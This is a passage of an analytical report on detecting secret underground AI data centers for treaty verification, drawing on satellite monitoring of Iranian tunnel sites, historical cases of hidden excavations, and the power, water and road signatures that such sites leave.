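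The July image showed that much of the change came from crews laying concrete on the roads and around the portals, flattening spoil heaps and removing some of the rock. The roads into the tunnels were still unpaved in spring 2025. Builders usually leave permanent paving until late in a project because heavy trucks would damage it. CSIS therefore concludes that crews have probably moved from excavation to construction inside the mountain.

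This is a reasonable inference, but the same signals could have other causes. A heap shrinks whenever crews remove more rock than they add, so some digging could continue while it gets smaller. Crews at Pickaxe Mountain had a use for the rock because they were burying the portal extensions. Radar brightness is ambiguous too, because very smooth concrete can reflect the pulse away from the satellite and look dark. Without the sharper images, an analyst would have struggled to tell a new road surface from a row of parked trucks.

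Preparing for an air attack could also have caused much of the change in 2026. Early that year The Jerusalem Post reported that the Institute had seen a rush to protect the site. Pouring concrete over portals would bring trucks and hard surfaces even if nobody was working inside. The best evidence of work inside comes from late June, when the Institute saw vehicles on the roads to the western portals. According to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026), the Institute took this as a sign that crews were still working in the tunnels as well as reinforcing the entrances, but the vehicles could have been there for either job.

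### What the images could not settle

In July 2026 reports appeared that Israeli intelligence had told the United States that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. CSIS says that its images can neither confirm nor refute this. It doubts that the site can enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuous, security inside the perimeter had not increased, and the images showed only construction vehicles. These observations are better evidence against a working enrichment plant than against storage, since Iran could keep crated centrifuges in an unfinished hall. Asked about the claim, President Trump said "They may have, we don’t have it on record", according to Sutherland and Cleary (2026), in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*

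A delivery is much harder to see than an excavation because it can be over in hours. CSIS says it would need to study daily activity to establish the site's normal routine. Outside analysts also depend on companies to sell them images. CSIS writes that no optical images from after Trump's threats in July were commercially available when it published, which is hard to reconcile with its own use of the August image. Still, any interruption of sales during a war would leave gaps when changes at the site mattered most.

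The images also don't show what the site is for. CSIS considers three possibilities, all of which could use similar tunnels: the centrifuge assembly plant that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, and other activities related to nuclear weapons, such as uranium metallurgy.

Inspectors could answer these questions, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has never visited the site. In June 2026 its director, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim agreement between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors. Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026) reports that Grossi said in September that images showed movement around the complex, but that inspectors did not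 know what was happening inside. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that he called for immediate access again at the UN Security Council in October.

By late November 2026, the United States had threatened to bomb the tunnels but had not done so. In July, Mint's *Is Pickaxe Mountain linked to Iran’s nuclear programme?* (2026) reported that the only thing destroyed there in either war was a vehicle on a spoil heap. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reported that on 26 November Trump named the mountain as the first target if strikes resumed, but said the United States had seen no real activity there. Less than three months earlier, CSIS had reported record road activity. Both could be true if Trump meant nuclear work, or if traffic had fallen since the summer.

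### From a centrifuge plant to a data center

The method of distinguishing excavation from fitting out should also work for a buried data center. Analysts could use archived Sentinel images to apply it even to a site whose excavation ended before an agreement took effect. The method is easier to use in Iran's desert than in farmland or forest, where harvests, logging and the seasons also change the amount of bare soil. In those places, an analyst would need to compare the site with similar ground nearby.

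Iran has also put more effort into protecting Pickaxe Mountain than into hiding it. The wall around the mountain, the concrete over the portals and the bends in the entrances make an attack harder, but they also make the site easier to spot. A state that cared mainly about secrecy could leave most of them out. It could also build shallower halls, because 20 metres of rock hides a server hall from a camera as well as 100 metres does. The dispute over depth therefore matters much less for finding a data center than for bombing a centrifuge plant.

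A newer Iranian site is a better test of whether observers can find an unannounced excavation. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes tunnels near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from Pickaxe Mountain. In November 2026 the Institute traced the first visible work there to December 2025. A new road appeared in January, a tunnel on the eastern edge by April and another in the west about two months later. By 24 November the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, security checkpoints and what looked like an explosives store.

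The Institute published these findings about eleven months after the first visible work. If observers found a 150 MW data center as quickly, it would still be at least two years from completion. But Behjatabad is unusually easy to find. It lies halfway between two of the world's most closely watched nuclear areas, and the Institute estimates that the finished complex will cover 19 square miles (about 49 square kilometres). The data center's yard, spoil heap and portals might cover only 10 hectares, in a valley that nobody has a reason to watch.

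Even the images of Behjatabad have not revealed its purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Cook that it could be a missile base because its location and entrances resemble those of other Iranian bases, but that it was too early to tell. The Institute does not rule out a nuclear purpose. Analysts studying Pickaxe Mountain could start from Iran's announcement and the enrichment plant next door, but they might have no announcement or related facility nearby to help them identify a data center in a remote valley.

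Computer deliveries would be as easy to miss as centrifuge deliveries. The cabinets for a 150 MW cluster would fill about 160 trucks, or fewer than three a day over two months. If three trucks arrived during a ten-hour working day and each stood outside the portal for an hour, an image taken during working hours would have about a one-in-four chance of showing any of them. From the outside, a closed truck carrying computers would look the same as one carrying pipes or cement. But unlike centrifuges in storage, which draw no power, a 150 MW data center needs a large supply of electricity and has to shed heat for as long as it runs.

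## How were earlier underground projects found or misread?

Outsiders noticed most of the secret excavations that are now well known, but they often misjudged what the tunnels were for. This section covers two German weapon sites in northern France, a North Korean tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow and China's unfinished plutonium plant 816. The record is good for the French sites, which Allied engineers inspected after their capture, but incomplete for Kumchang-ri and Fordow and very sparse for 816.

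### Railway tracks in northern France

In 1943 Germany was preparing to attack London from northern France with new long-range weapons, including the V-2 ballistic missile. Photo interpreters at the Allied Central Interpretation Unit in England searched aerial photographs of the region for the launch sites.

At Mimoyecques, near Calais, German engineers began laying railway track in September 1943. The interpreters noticed it that month because it looped towards tunnels in a chalk hill. In October the engineers started digging shafts into the hill. They hid one shaft under a haystack, but the haystack fell apart, perhaps in a gale, and an interpreter named André Kenny saw the opening, a winch and a pulley.

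The interpreters found the site almost at once, but they never worked out what it was. The shafts sloped at 50 degrees and were meant to hold 25 guns, each 127 metres long and pointing at London. The Allies didn't know Germany was developing such a gun, later called the V-3. They believed the V-2 needed a launching tube, so they mistook the shafts for rocket launchers.

Human sources came closer to the truth. French agents reported in 1943 that Germany planned to use weapons like giant mortars, sunk into the ground and served by railway. An agent of British intelligence described a tube 40 to 50 metres long, which he called a "rocket launching cannon". The analysts assumed the tube was for launching the rocket they already knew about, and that the shafts were vents for the launch gas. Little else leaked out, because most of the workers were German. In 1944 British officials even agreed to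 kidnap a German technician, but nobody attempted it.

Canadian troops captured Mimoyecques in September 1944. A British mission under Colonel Terence Sanders then identified the gun, and its report reached the war cabinet in March 1945. The mistake did the Allies little harm, because they had been bombing the site since November 1943 anyway. Observers enforcing an AI agreement would have less freedom to act on a guess, since they would need some reason to believe a tunnel was meant for computers before demanding an inspection.

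In August 1943, builders laid long railway sidings into a disused chalk quarry at Wizernes, near Saint-Omer, and Allied aircraft photographed the work that month. At the time Germany planned only to store missiles there. At the end of September, Hitler's engineers proposed a much larger project, a bombproof launch base with 7 kilometres of tunnels under a concrete dome 71 metres across. Work on the dome began in November, and photo interpreters reported it the same month. In January 1944 reconnaissance aircraft also recorded the camouflage put up on the hilltop to hide the dome.

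The quarry already contained bare chalk and cut slopes, so digging there should have been harder to notice than on an untouched hill, but the sidings revealed the work. The site's purpose remained unclear until the Allies captured it. Sanders concluded from the tunnels' dimensions that it was suitable for the V-2, but could not rule out a rocket 50% longer. Late in 1943, a Belgian, Jacques de Duve, had told the British security service MI5 about a rocket site at Saint-Omer, but MI5 did not believe him and interned him for the rest of the war.

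### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

American analysts reportedly discovered Kumchang-ri, north of the North Korean city of Kusong, in 1989, when satellite images showed crews working on tunnels and pipelines. The date digging began is not public, so it is impossible to tell how quickly the analysts noticed it.

The site became a diplomatic problem in 1998. Four years earlier, North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. A secret underground reactor, or a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, would have broken that agreement. The Arms Control Association reported that Congress approved $35 million for the oil only if the president could certify that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the accord.

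North Korean officials said the tunnels were for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI, which spells the name differently. They later accepted 600,000 tons of food instead, worth about as much as they had first demanded, and the two governments announced an agreement on 16 March 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints the official account of the visit, in which fourteen Americans spent 20 to 22 May at the site.

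The U.S. State Department said inspectors in North Korea found "a large, empty tunnel complex". It added that the work had not reached the stage where equipment other than construction machinery would be expected. The lack of such equipment was therefore weak evidence about North Korea's plans.

The shape of the tunnels was better evidence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the final report, the excavation was almost complete, and its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially one like North Korea's at Yongbyon. The site was not well designed for extracting plutonium either. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the tunnels unchanged in May 2000.

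North Korea had two months between the agreement and the first visit, long enough to remove machines. But almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and stripping out floors, linings and cable mounts without leaving marks would have been much harder. Critics argue more convincingly, as NTI also reports, that North Korea could still have converted the site to nuclear use later. The purpose of the tunnels is not publicly known. The Americans were wrong if they thought the site already held a nuclear plant, but they may have been right to suspect that North Korea wanted one there.

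Checking the layout would be less useful for identifying a data center than a reactor. A reactor needs a large chamber for its core, but server halls 15 metres wide and 9 metres high could be mistaken for storage. Inspectors who arrived before the racks were installed would find large, empty tunnels. Their best clue might be pipe and cable galleries much larger than a warehouse would need.

### What images could show at Fordow

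Iran first told the IAEA about Fordow, near Qom, in a letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain publicly revealed the site.

The IAEA reported in November 2009 that it had obtained commercial satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran said that work on the plant itself began later, in the second half of 2007, when its nuclear agency took over the site. Outside analysts could have bought images of the mountain years before the announcement, but they would have needed a reason to choose that mountain, and tunnel entrances there could have belonged to an ammunition store or a shelter.

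The three governments knew more. American officials told reporters on the day of the announcement that they had followed the site for several years. They said they had waited for strong evidence that the site was for centrifuges, because early construction of this kind can serve several purposes. They did not say how much of that evidence came from agents, intercepted messages or satellites.

The contribution of human sources therefore has to be partly inferred. Images could show the location, dates and pace of the work, but not the inside of the halls or Iran's plan to install about 3,000 centrifuges there. IAEA inspectors found no centrifuges when they visited in October 2009, so there had been no centrifuge deliveries for a satellite to photograph. The conclusion that Iran was building an enrichment plant very probably depended on people, documents or intercepted messages.

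More evidence appeared in 2018, when Israel took a large collection of nuclear documents from Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security studied them and concluded that Iran had begun Fordow in the early 2000s as part of a nuclear weapons programme and had intended to make weapon-grade uranium there.

### China's plant 816

Plant 816, in a mountain near Chongqing, is a much larger excavation. China wanted to duplicate its first plutonium complex somewhere less exposed to Soviet or American attack. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, dates the decision to 1966 and the start of construction to February 1967. China's instructions were to build such plants "near mountains, scattered and concealed". Construction was so slow that in 1968 China decided to build another complex at Guangyuan, whose reactor was running by 1973. Work on 816 ended in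 1984, according to Zhang and Podvig (2010), in *Project 816*, and the plant never operated.

Chinese television reported figures for the excavation of an underground nuclear facility in Chongqing when the site opened to tourists in April 2010. Open Source Center's *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), a translation by an American intelligence office, gives 1.51 million cubic metres of excavated rock and 21 kilometres of tunnels and passages. The tallest part is almost 80 metres high. More than 20,000 soldiers dug around the clock for eight years.

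No independent survey of the plant appears to be public, but the figures are consistent with each other. Dividing the volume by the length gives an average cross-section of 72 square metres, which is plausible for a mixture of tunnels and large halls. Excavation averaged about 520 cubic metres a day over eight years, almost the same as at the Gjøvik ice hockey hall. If the volume was measured in place, before the rock was broken up, the cavity would be large enough for an AI data center of about 420 MW at the central estimate. The loose rock would come to almost 2.3 million cubic metres, enough to cover 23 hectares to a depth of 10 metres. The builders may have tipped some of it into the nearby Wu River, but they could hardly have hidden all the work from satellites.

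It is not known whether American analysts saw the site or what they thought it was. No declassified imagery report appears to describe it. Zhang and Podvig write that the site had never appeared publicly before April 2010, and that until then China had been known to have two plutonium complexes. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* (2010) notes that China had declassified the site in 2002 or 2003, depending on the account.

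The silence does not prove that the United States missed the plant, because most of the relevant images stayed secret. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the KH-7 spy satellites flew their last mission in June 1967, four months after construction began. The less detailed CORONA satellites flew until May 1972. The government has released the images from both programmes, except KH-7 images of Israel. The KH-8 satellites, which replaced the KH-7, commonly recorded details 15 centimetres across, but the government had not declassified any of their images when the institute published its account. A historian could search the CORONA images for portals and spoil from the first five years of construction.

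A declassified CIA report describes two missile launch sites under construction near Te-ling-ha in western China, each with a large drive-through tunnel and rails extending from the tunnel entrances. The analysts could already identify a probable fuel store, an underground command post and a protected communications building nearby, all common features of Chinese launch sites. They understood the tunnels because they had seen the same arrangement elsewhere. Nobody has yet seen a secret underground AI data center, so analysts have no such pattern to compare a new site with.

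Spoil played a larger part at Xishan, a bunker complex for China's leaders. Unredacted's *Locations of Chinese Underground Command Centers Revealed* (2012) reports that American analysts identified its entrance in 1984 because satellite images showed troops removing huge quantities of rock and dirt. The troops were enlarging an existing bunker, whose original excavation had apparently not led the analysts to the entrance. Without the extension, they might have kept missing it. If a data center operator dug everything at once and later only replaced the chips, analysts who missed the first excavation would have no later one to detect.

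### Seen, seen early, understood?

| Site | Digging began | Outsiders noticed | First sign or source | What outsiders concluded | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimoyecques | October 1943, track from September | September 1943 | Railway loops in aerial photographs | Launch site for rockets | Battery of giant guns |
| Wizernes | Late 1943, track from August | August 1943 | Railway sidings in an old quarry | Part of the secret-weapons programme, exact use unclear | V-2 launch base |
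| Kumchang-ri | Not public, 1989 at the latest | Reportedly 1989 | Tunnels and pipelines in satellite images | Possible reactor or plutonium plant | Empty tunnels, purpose unknown |
| Fordow | Construction visible from 2002 | Governments several years before 2009, the public in September 2009 | Not public | Enrichment plant | Enrichment plant, begun for a weapons programme |
| Plant 816 | February 1967 | Governments unknown, the public by April 2010 | China's own disclosure | No released assessment | Unfinished plutonium plant |

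A search for digging will work best if outsiders usually see the digging, see it early and understand its purpose. The cases suggest that outsiders do usually see it, though whether they did at 816 is unclear. In France and at Kumchang-ri, imagery drew attention to the sites. Imagery also recorded the work at Fordow, but the governments have not revealed whether images or a human source led them there.

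Whether outsiders notice early enough depends on what they want to prevent. The interpreters in France spotted the railway tracks before the main tunnelling had started. At Fordow, the three governments revealed the site before Iran had installed any centrifuges, which was early enough to put pressure on Iran. But that was seven years after the first construction visible in the images, and a state could finish a 150 MW data center in three or four years.

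The record of identifying a site's purpose is much worse. Fordow is the only site whose main use outsiders correctly identified before they entered, and they probably had more than images to go on. This is partly because analysts tended to see the weapon they already feared. In France they were looking for rockets and overlooked a gun. In North Korea they were worried about plutonium, so a large tunnel with pipelines looked like a place to make it. Analysts searching for hidden data centers could easily mistake a pumped-storage plant or a military depot for one in the same way.

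Such mistakes can be expensive. Arranging the visit to Kumchang-ri took months of talks, and the food aid was worth about $300 million. If one suspicious tunnel in ten contained a data center, observers would have to investigate an average of nine tunnels without one for every site they found. An agreement that gave inspectors a right to visit would greatly reduce the time and money spent on each false alarm.

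### The sites that nobody found

These cases cannot show how often secret digging escapes notice. If observers had found only one secret tunnel in ten, a list of the tunnels they found would still contain only successes. They could have missed many sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, reported in 1999 that there were hundreds of underground installations worldwide, with many more under construction. The few famous cases are a poor sample of these, because historians and journalists write about the ones that caused a war scare or a diplomatic crisis.

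Intelligence services also keep many of their discoveries secret. If the three governments had never spoken about Fordow, outsiders might now think they had failed to detect it. Analysts rarely publish their findings when they correctly dismiss a tunnel as part of a railway, so misreadings like Kumchang-ri are probably overrepresented in the public record.

A fairer sample would consist of sites that became known for reasons unrelated to detection. Northern France comes closest, because the Allies captured the whole region in 1944 and their engineers could have come across any large site that the interpreters had missed. Sanders's mission studied four large sites, all of which the Allies had already bombed. This is some evidence that the interpreters had not missed any large sites, although the mission may have gone to those four because they were on the target list. The Allies were also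 flying over the area constantly, which no peacetime observer could do with aircraft.

Plant 816 also belongs in this sample, because China revealed it itself. Public observers missed it for more than three decades. Whether American intelligence detected it is unknown, and will remain so until the US government releases more of its old reports. One favourable wartime case and one uncertain Cold War case are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

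### What commercial imagery has changed

A project like plant 816 would be much harder to hide from the public today. From 1972 anyone could buy images from America's Landsat satellites, which passed over the same ground every 18 days. But their pixels were about 80 metres wide, far too coarse to show a tunnel entrance or a truck. The Sentinel-2 satellites now pass over most land about every five days and take images with 10-metre pixels, and commercial images are sharper.

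Frequent passes matter most in cloudy places such as Chongqing. Suppose clouds hide a valley on two passes out of three. A satellite that passes twice in two months has a 44% chance of missing the ground both times. With twelve passes, the chance of missing it every time is below 1%. Cloudy days tend to come in runs, so the real chances of missing it are higher, but a two-year dig would almost certainly appear in many clear images.

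Private analysts have used commercial satellite images to find secret construction. *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China's missile program* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes how researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Others had found another missile field in June, and within days of the new discovery private analysts identified new underground facilities at a Chinese nuclear test site. But conditions were favourable, because more than 100 silos form a pattern, analysts knew from the June discovery what to look for, and a known test site attracts attention.

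Repeated images can also help show what a site is for once it is operating. Kobayashi (2026), in *China's Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation*, concluded that a new plant in Gansu province had probably started up, because images since January 2026 showed steam coming periodically from equipment beside it. A single image could have missed the steam. But the equipment stands on the surface and Kobayashi already knew what the plant was for, so steam from a mountain whose use is unknown would be harder to interpret.

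The main limit has moved from taking satellite images to examining them. A heap covering 23 hectares would fill about 2,300 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so software that compares images could flag it easily. The software would also flag quarries, road cuttings and building sites, and somebody would have to sort through the results. Even at Behjatabad, in a closely watched part of Iran, about eleven months passed between the first visible work and the published findings.

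A human source can greatly narrow this search. If a defector names a mountain, analysts can check archived images of it to see whether and when anyone dug there, instead of comparing thousands of places. Allied analysts could have checked de Duve's report about Saint-Omer this way in 1943, because the Allies had already photographed the sidings at Wizernes.

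## What do power lines, substations, water supply and access roads reveal?

Power lines can also narrow the search, because they lead to whatever uses the electricity. Like substations, water pipes and roads, they remain after the drills and trucks have left. The size of the electrical connections limits how much power a hidden site can use. It is a weaker guide to how much the site does use, because a builder can install more capacity than the site needs.

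### Connections for the three reference sites

Almost all large sites receive three-phase power, for which

*current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)*

The 150 MW site could draw about 210 MW at its peak, including cooling, if it has the same ratio of peak power to IT load as Schneider Electric's plan. That would require 3,500 amperes at 34.5 kilovolts (kV), a local distribution voltage, and several parallel lines to carry it, but only about 530 amperes at 230 kV. The 1,000 MW site, with a peak of 1,400 MW, would draw 3,500 amperes at 230 kV and 1,600 at 500 kV. Larger sites therefore use higher voltages, which require taller towers and wider cleared strips.

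A planned data center in Fairfax County, Virginia, is a good model for the 150 MW reference site. Its developer asked the local utility, Dominion Energy, for 176 MW. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Hearing Examiner's Ruling* (2024) describes Dominion's plan for two 230 kV circuits on shared towers, in a new strip 30 metres wide and 1.4 kilometres long. The circuits end at a 2-hectare substation with four transformers, each rated at 84 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 84 MW. With one transformer out of service, the other three could still supply the reference site's peak. The regulator approved the line in August 2025, with eight towers 37 metres high, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulator Approves Electricity Transmission Line and Towers in Alexandria*. Dominion expected construction to take 18 months.

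The conductors on this line have a summer rating of 1,573 MVA, almost nine times what the developer requested and more than the 1,000 MW site would need. An analyst couldn't tell a 150 MW site from a 1,000 MW one by the line alone. The transformers are a better guide, since their combined rating is less than twice the requested load. Even counting circuits can be difficult. In the CIA's *New 220-Kilovolt Power Line Anzhero-Sudzhensk to the City of Tomsk, USSR*, photo interpreters worked out from a tower's shadow that the line could probably carry two circuits, but couldn't tell whether the builders had strung one or both.

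The nearest model for the largest reference site, at 1,000 MW, is Meta's data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The utility Entergy Louisiana (2025) says the main substation there will cover about 22 hectares. The Center Square reports that regulatory filings also include two 500 kV lines, each 48 kilometres long, and six substations that Meta will build itself. But Meta's data center will use more than 1,000 MW. The first three gas-fired power plants for it have a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Scaling up the Virginia substation instead gives 16 hectares and about 32 transformers for the 1,000 MW site.

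A 10 MW site needs much less. The Virginia substation has room for up to sixteen 34.5 kV circuits, and one would be enough. Entergy Louisiana upgraded its network to deliver 10 MW just for the construction work at Meta's site. The operator of a small buried data center could keep using the line that powered the drills and fans during construction, so an observer would see no new power line.

| IT load | Grid connection | Transformers | Substation | Gas turbines instead |
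|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1 or 2 circuits at about 35 kV | 2 of about 15 MVA | 0.1 to 0.2 ha | 2 of 15 MW |
| 150 MW | 2 circuits at 230 kV | 4 of 84 MVA | 2 ha | 16 of 15 MW |
| 1,000 MW | 2 or more circuits at 500 kV | About 32 of 84 MVA, plus larger ones for the 500 kV supply | 16 to 22 ha | 2 plants of 754 MW |

In a forest, the strip cleared for a power line can be easier to see than the spoil. A 20-kilometre strip as wide as the one for the Virginia line would cover 60 hectares, while the rock from the 150 MW site, heaped 10 metres deep, would cover 8 hectares.

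### Power without the grid

An operator can avoid a grid connection by burning fuel on site, but the fuel has to be delivered. If the generators turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, the 10 MW site would burn about 70,000 litres of diesel a day, or two to three tanker loads. The 150 MW site would need about 35 tankers a day and the 1,000 MW site about 230. Trucks could plausibly supply the smallest site, but the larger ones would need a gas pipeline. Builders normally bury such pipelines, leaving a treeless strip and a fenced valve station at each end.

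Gas turbines inside the mountain would need large openings for air and exhaust, as diesel generators do, and turbines outside are easy to see. Large power plants also take up a lot of land. *Dominion Energy planning multibillion-dollar power plant in Cumberland* (Janney, 2026) describes a 3,000 MW gas plant on a site of about 360 hectares, though much of that may stay empty. A dedicated power plant doesn't necessarily eliminate the need for transmission lines. Meta's site will eventually have ten gas plants with a total capacity of about 7,500 MW, but the expansion also includes about 390 kilometres of new 500 kV line, according to *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (Shreveport-Bossier Journal, 2026).

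A data center beside an existing hydropower or nuclear plant would be harder to notice. If the hydropower station is itself underground, a few hundred metres of cable in a tunnel could connect the two. The station's outgoing lines would look the same as before, because satellite images don't show how much current the lines carry. An observer could estimate a hydropower station's output from the river's flow and the height the water falls, but would need grid data to discover that less electricity was leaving the station than it produced. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that reactors like those in naval ships could generate power covertly. Such a reactor would need neither a power line nor regular fuel deliveries, but it would need its own cooling.

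### What the operator can bury

The easiest part to hide is the last few kilometres of the connection. For another data center, Dominion Energy has presented an option that puts the substation elsewhere and runs underground cables from it beneath the road. In open country, the builder digs a trench a metre or two wide, with room beside it for machines and soil. High-voltage cable comes on drums that hold perhaps 500 to 1,000 metres, so workers also dig a pit several metres long wherever two lengths join. On farmland, the trench can disappear from view after a season or two. In a forest, the strip usually stays clear of trees because roots can damage the cables and repair crews need access.

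An underground cable must join an overhead line at a terminal station, a small fenced yard where a final tower and insulators bring the conductors down to the ground. A line that ends at such a yard with no factory or town nearby is suspicious. The operator could instead run the buried cables from a substation that already serves a town. But the substation would need extra transformers, which an observer could compare with the needs of the customers it appears to serve.

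Large transformers are much harder to put underground than cables. One rated at 84 MVA weighs on the order of 100 tonnes and contains a lot of flammable oil. It needs its own fireproof room, ventilation and a tunnel wide enough to bring in a replacement. Still, Lefdal keeps its transformers inside the mountain, as do many underground hydropower stations. Operators can also enclose a surface substation in a building. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, those in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may do this to control the substation's temperature. An ordinary roof then hides the transformers, but the incoming line usually remains visible.

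### How much water does the site need?

Water demand depends almost entirely on the type of cooling. A closed loop, in which the same water circulates between the racks and outdoor radiators, needs a few tens of cubic metres per MW to fill and very little afterwards, so tankers could supply it. Evaporative cooling uses about 35 cubic metres a day per MW, plus roughly a quarter more to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. An operator can also pump river or sea water through the site once and return it warmer. The table assumes that this water warms by 10°C and that all water flows through the pipes at 1.5 metres per second.

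| IT load | Evaporative cooling | Pipe diameter | River or sea water | Pipe diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 440 m³ a day | 7 cm | 0.24 m³ a second | 45 cm |
| 150 MW | 6,600 m³ a day | 26 cm | 3.6 m³ a second | 1.7 m |
| 1,000 MW | 44,000 m³ a day | 66 cm | 24 m³ a second | 4.5 m |

The supply pipe for evaporative cooling is small enough to bury easily, even for a 1,000 MW site. The pumping station could be a shed beside a river or a few wells. A storage pond would be more visible. A pond 3 metres deep that held a week's supply for the 150 MW site would cover 1.5 hectares, about as much as a large farm reservoir or a pond for making artificial snow.

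Using river or sea water directly requires much larger structures. The 150 MW site would need a large pumping station and an intake with screens to keep out fish and debris. Lifting 3.6 cubic metres a second by 200 metres would take about 9 MW, unless the operator recovered some of the energy from the returning water. An observer can therefore concentrate on hills close to the shore and not far above it. The intake itself may be under water, but building it usually requires barges or a temporary dam. All the heat eventually leaves the mountain in water or air, where thermal sensors may detect it.

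Documents can make a site's water demand look far larger than it is. A permit for one building at Google's Omaha site lists a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 9 cubic metres a second, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. But that water circulates between the cooling towers and the building, and only about 1% of it evaporates on each pass. An analyst who mistook this flow for the site's consumption would look for a supply pipe ten times too wide.

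### Roads built for heavy loads

A road for two-way truck traffic is usually at least three times as wide as the trucks, which means 8 or 9 metres for ordinary tipper trucks and more for mining trucks. Builders try to keep long slopes below about 10%, because loaded trucks climb slowly and their brakes can overheat on the way down. At a slope of 8%, a road to a portal 200 metres above the valley is 2.5 kilometres long and often has several hairpin bends.

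Transformers place greater demands on the road. A 100-tonne transformer on a 50-tonne trailer needs 12 axles to keep each axle's load to about 12.5 tonnes. Such a vehicle is often more than 30 metres long, so bends may need a radius of at least 25 metres and extra width on the inside. Every bridge has to bear the combined weight, and slopes above about 6% may require a second tractor. These figures are rough because hauliers can choose different trailers and take bends at walking pace.

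A broad road with reinforced bridges looks out of place if it ends at a small portal. A quarry could need such a road, but its pit would keep growing. Wind farms also need roads with wide bends so that trucks can deliver the blades, but the turbines are easy to see. An operator could let plants cover the edges of the road after construction, but the cut slopes and wide bends would remain.

The operator can also avoid building such a road by using ten or more small transformers instead of the four large ones, or by keeping the transformers in the valley and running cables up to the halls. The computers don't need a special road either, since an ordinary heavy truck can carry even the 16-tonne units Lefdal expects. An unusually strong road is therefore useful evidence of a buried data center, but its absence is only weak evidence against one. If trucks carried the rock away, the road must at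 least be wide enough for them.

### What surface data centers have taught analysts

The Federation of American Scientists examined two known sites, a data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Khazna, the developer at Ajman, announced in October 2024 that it had started work on the 100 MW center. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that crews hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The images were a better guide to progress than the company's announcements, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

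At Colossus, the study used the size of a substation to estimate part of the site's power capacity. The local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two substations. A third was about as large as the second, so the study inferred another 150 MW, which the utility's figures confirmed. The inference worked because the same utility had built both substations for the same customer. In an unfamiliar country, the error could be much larger.

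Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus in April 2025, although xAI's permits covered only 15. By October, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

According to the study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because many of the buildings look generic. Nearby substations may serve other customers, and power plants may be far away. The study covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so it provides no evidence that analysts could recognise a 10 MW site from these features.

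Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment. Its analysts count the units and fans, measure them, and use data from hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate:

*IT load = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had used the same data to adjust the model. Epoch AI expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

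Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment, so the model can't cover them.

Epoch AI also uses permits, which often list the number and capacity of backup generators. Cleanview traces on-site power plants through air-quality permits that name the turbine models, and uses satellite images to check whether construction has started. Epoch AI estimates that it has located only 46% of the world's AI computing power as of 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from an earlier figure of 15%.

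Burial removes some of these clues and weakens others:

| Clue at a surface site | At a buried site |
|---|---|
| Size and shape of the main building | Gone |
| Foundations that show the planned rows of racks | Gone |
| Fans and cooling towers | Visible if the cooling plant is outside, absent if the site uses river or sea water |
| Backup generators | Can go underground, but need air intakes and exhausts |
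| Gas turbines | Usually visible |
| Substation and power line | Usually visible, but possibly some distance from the portal |
| Permits and company announcements | Missing or false if the state wants secrecy |

The fan count remains useful if the operator leaves all the cooling equipment outside in one place. A site that cools half its load with river water would have half as many fans, so the estimate would be half the true load. A second estimate based on the substation would help expose the error.

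### Finding the load in the grid

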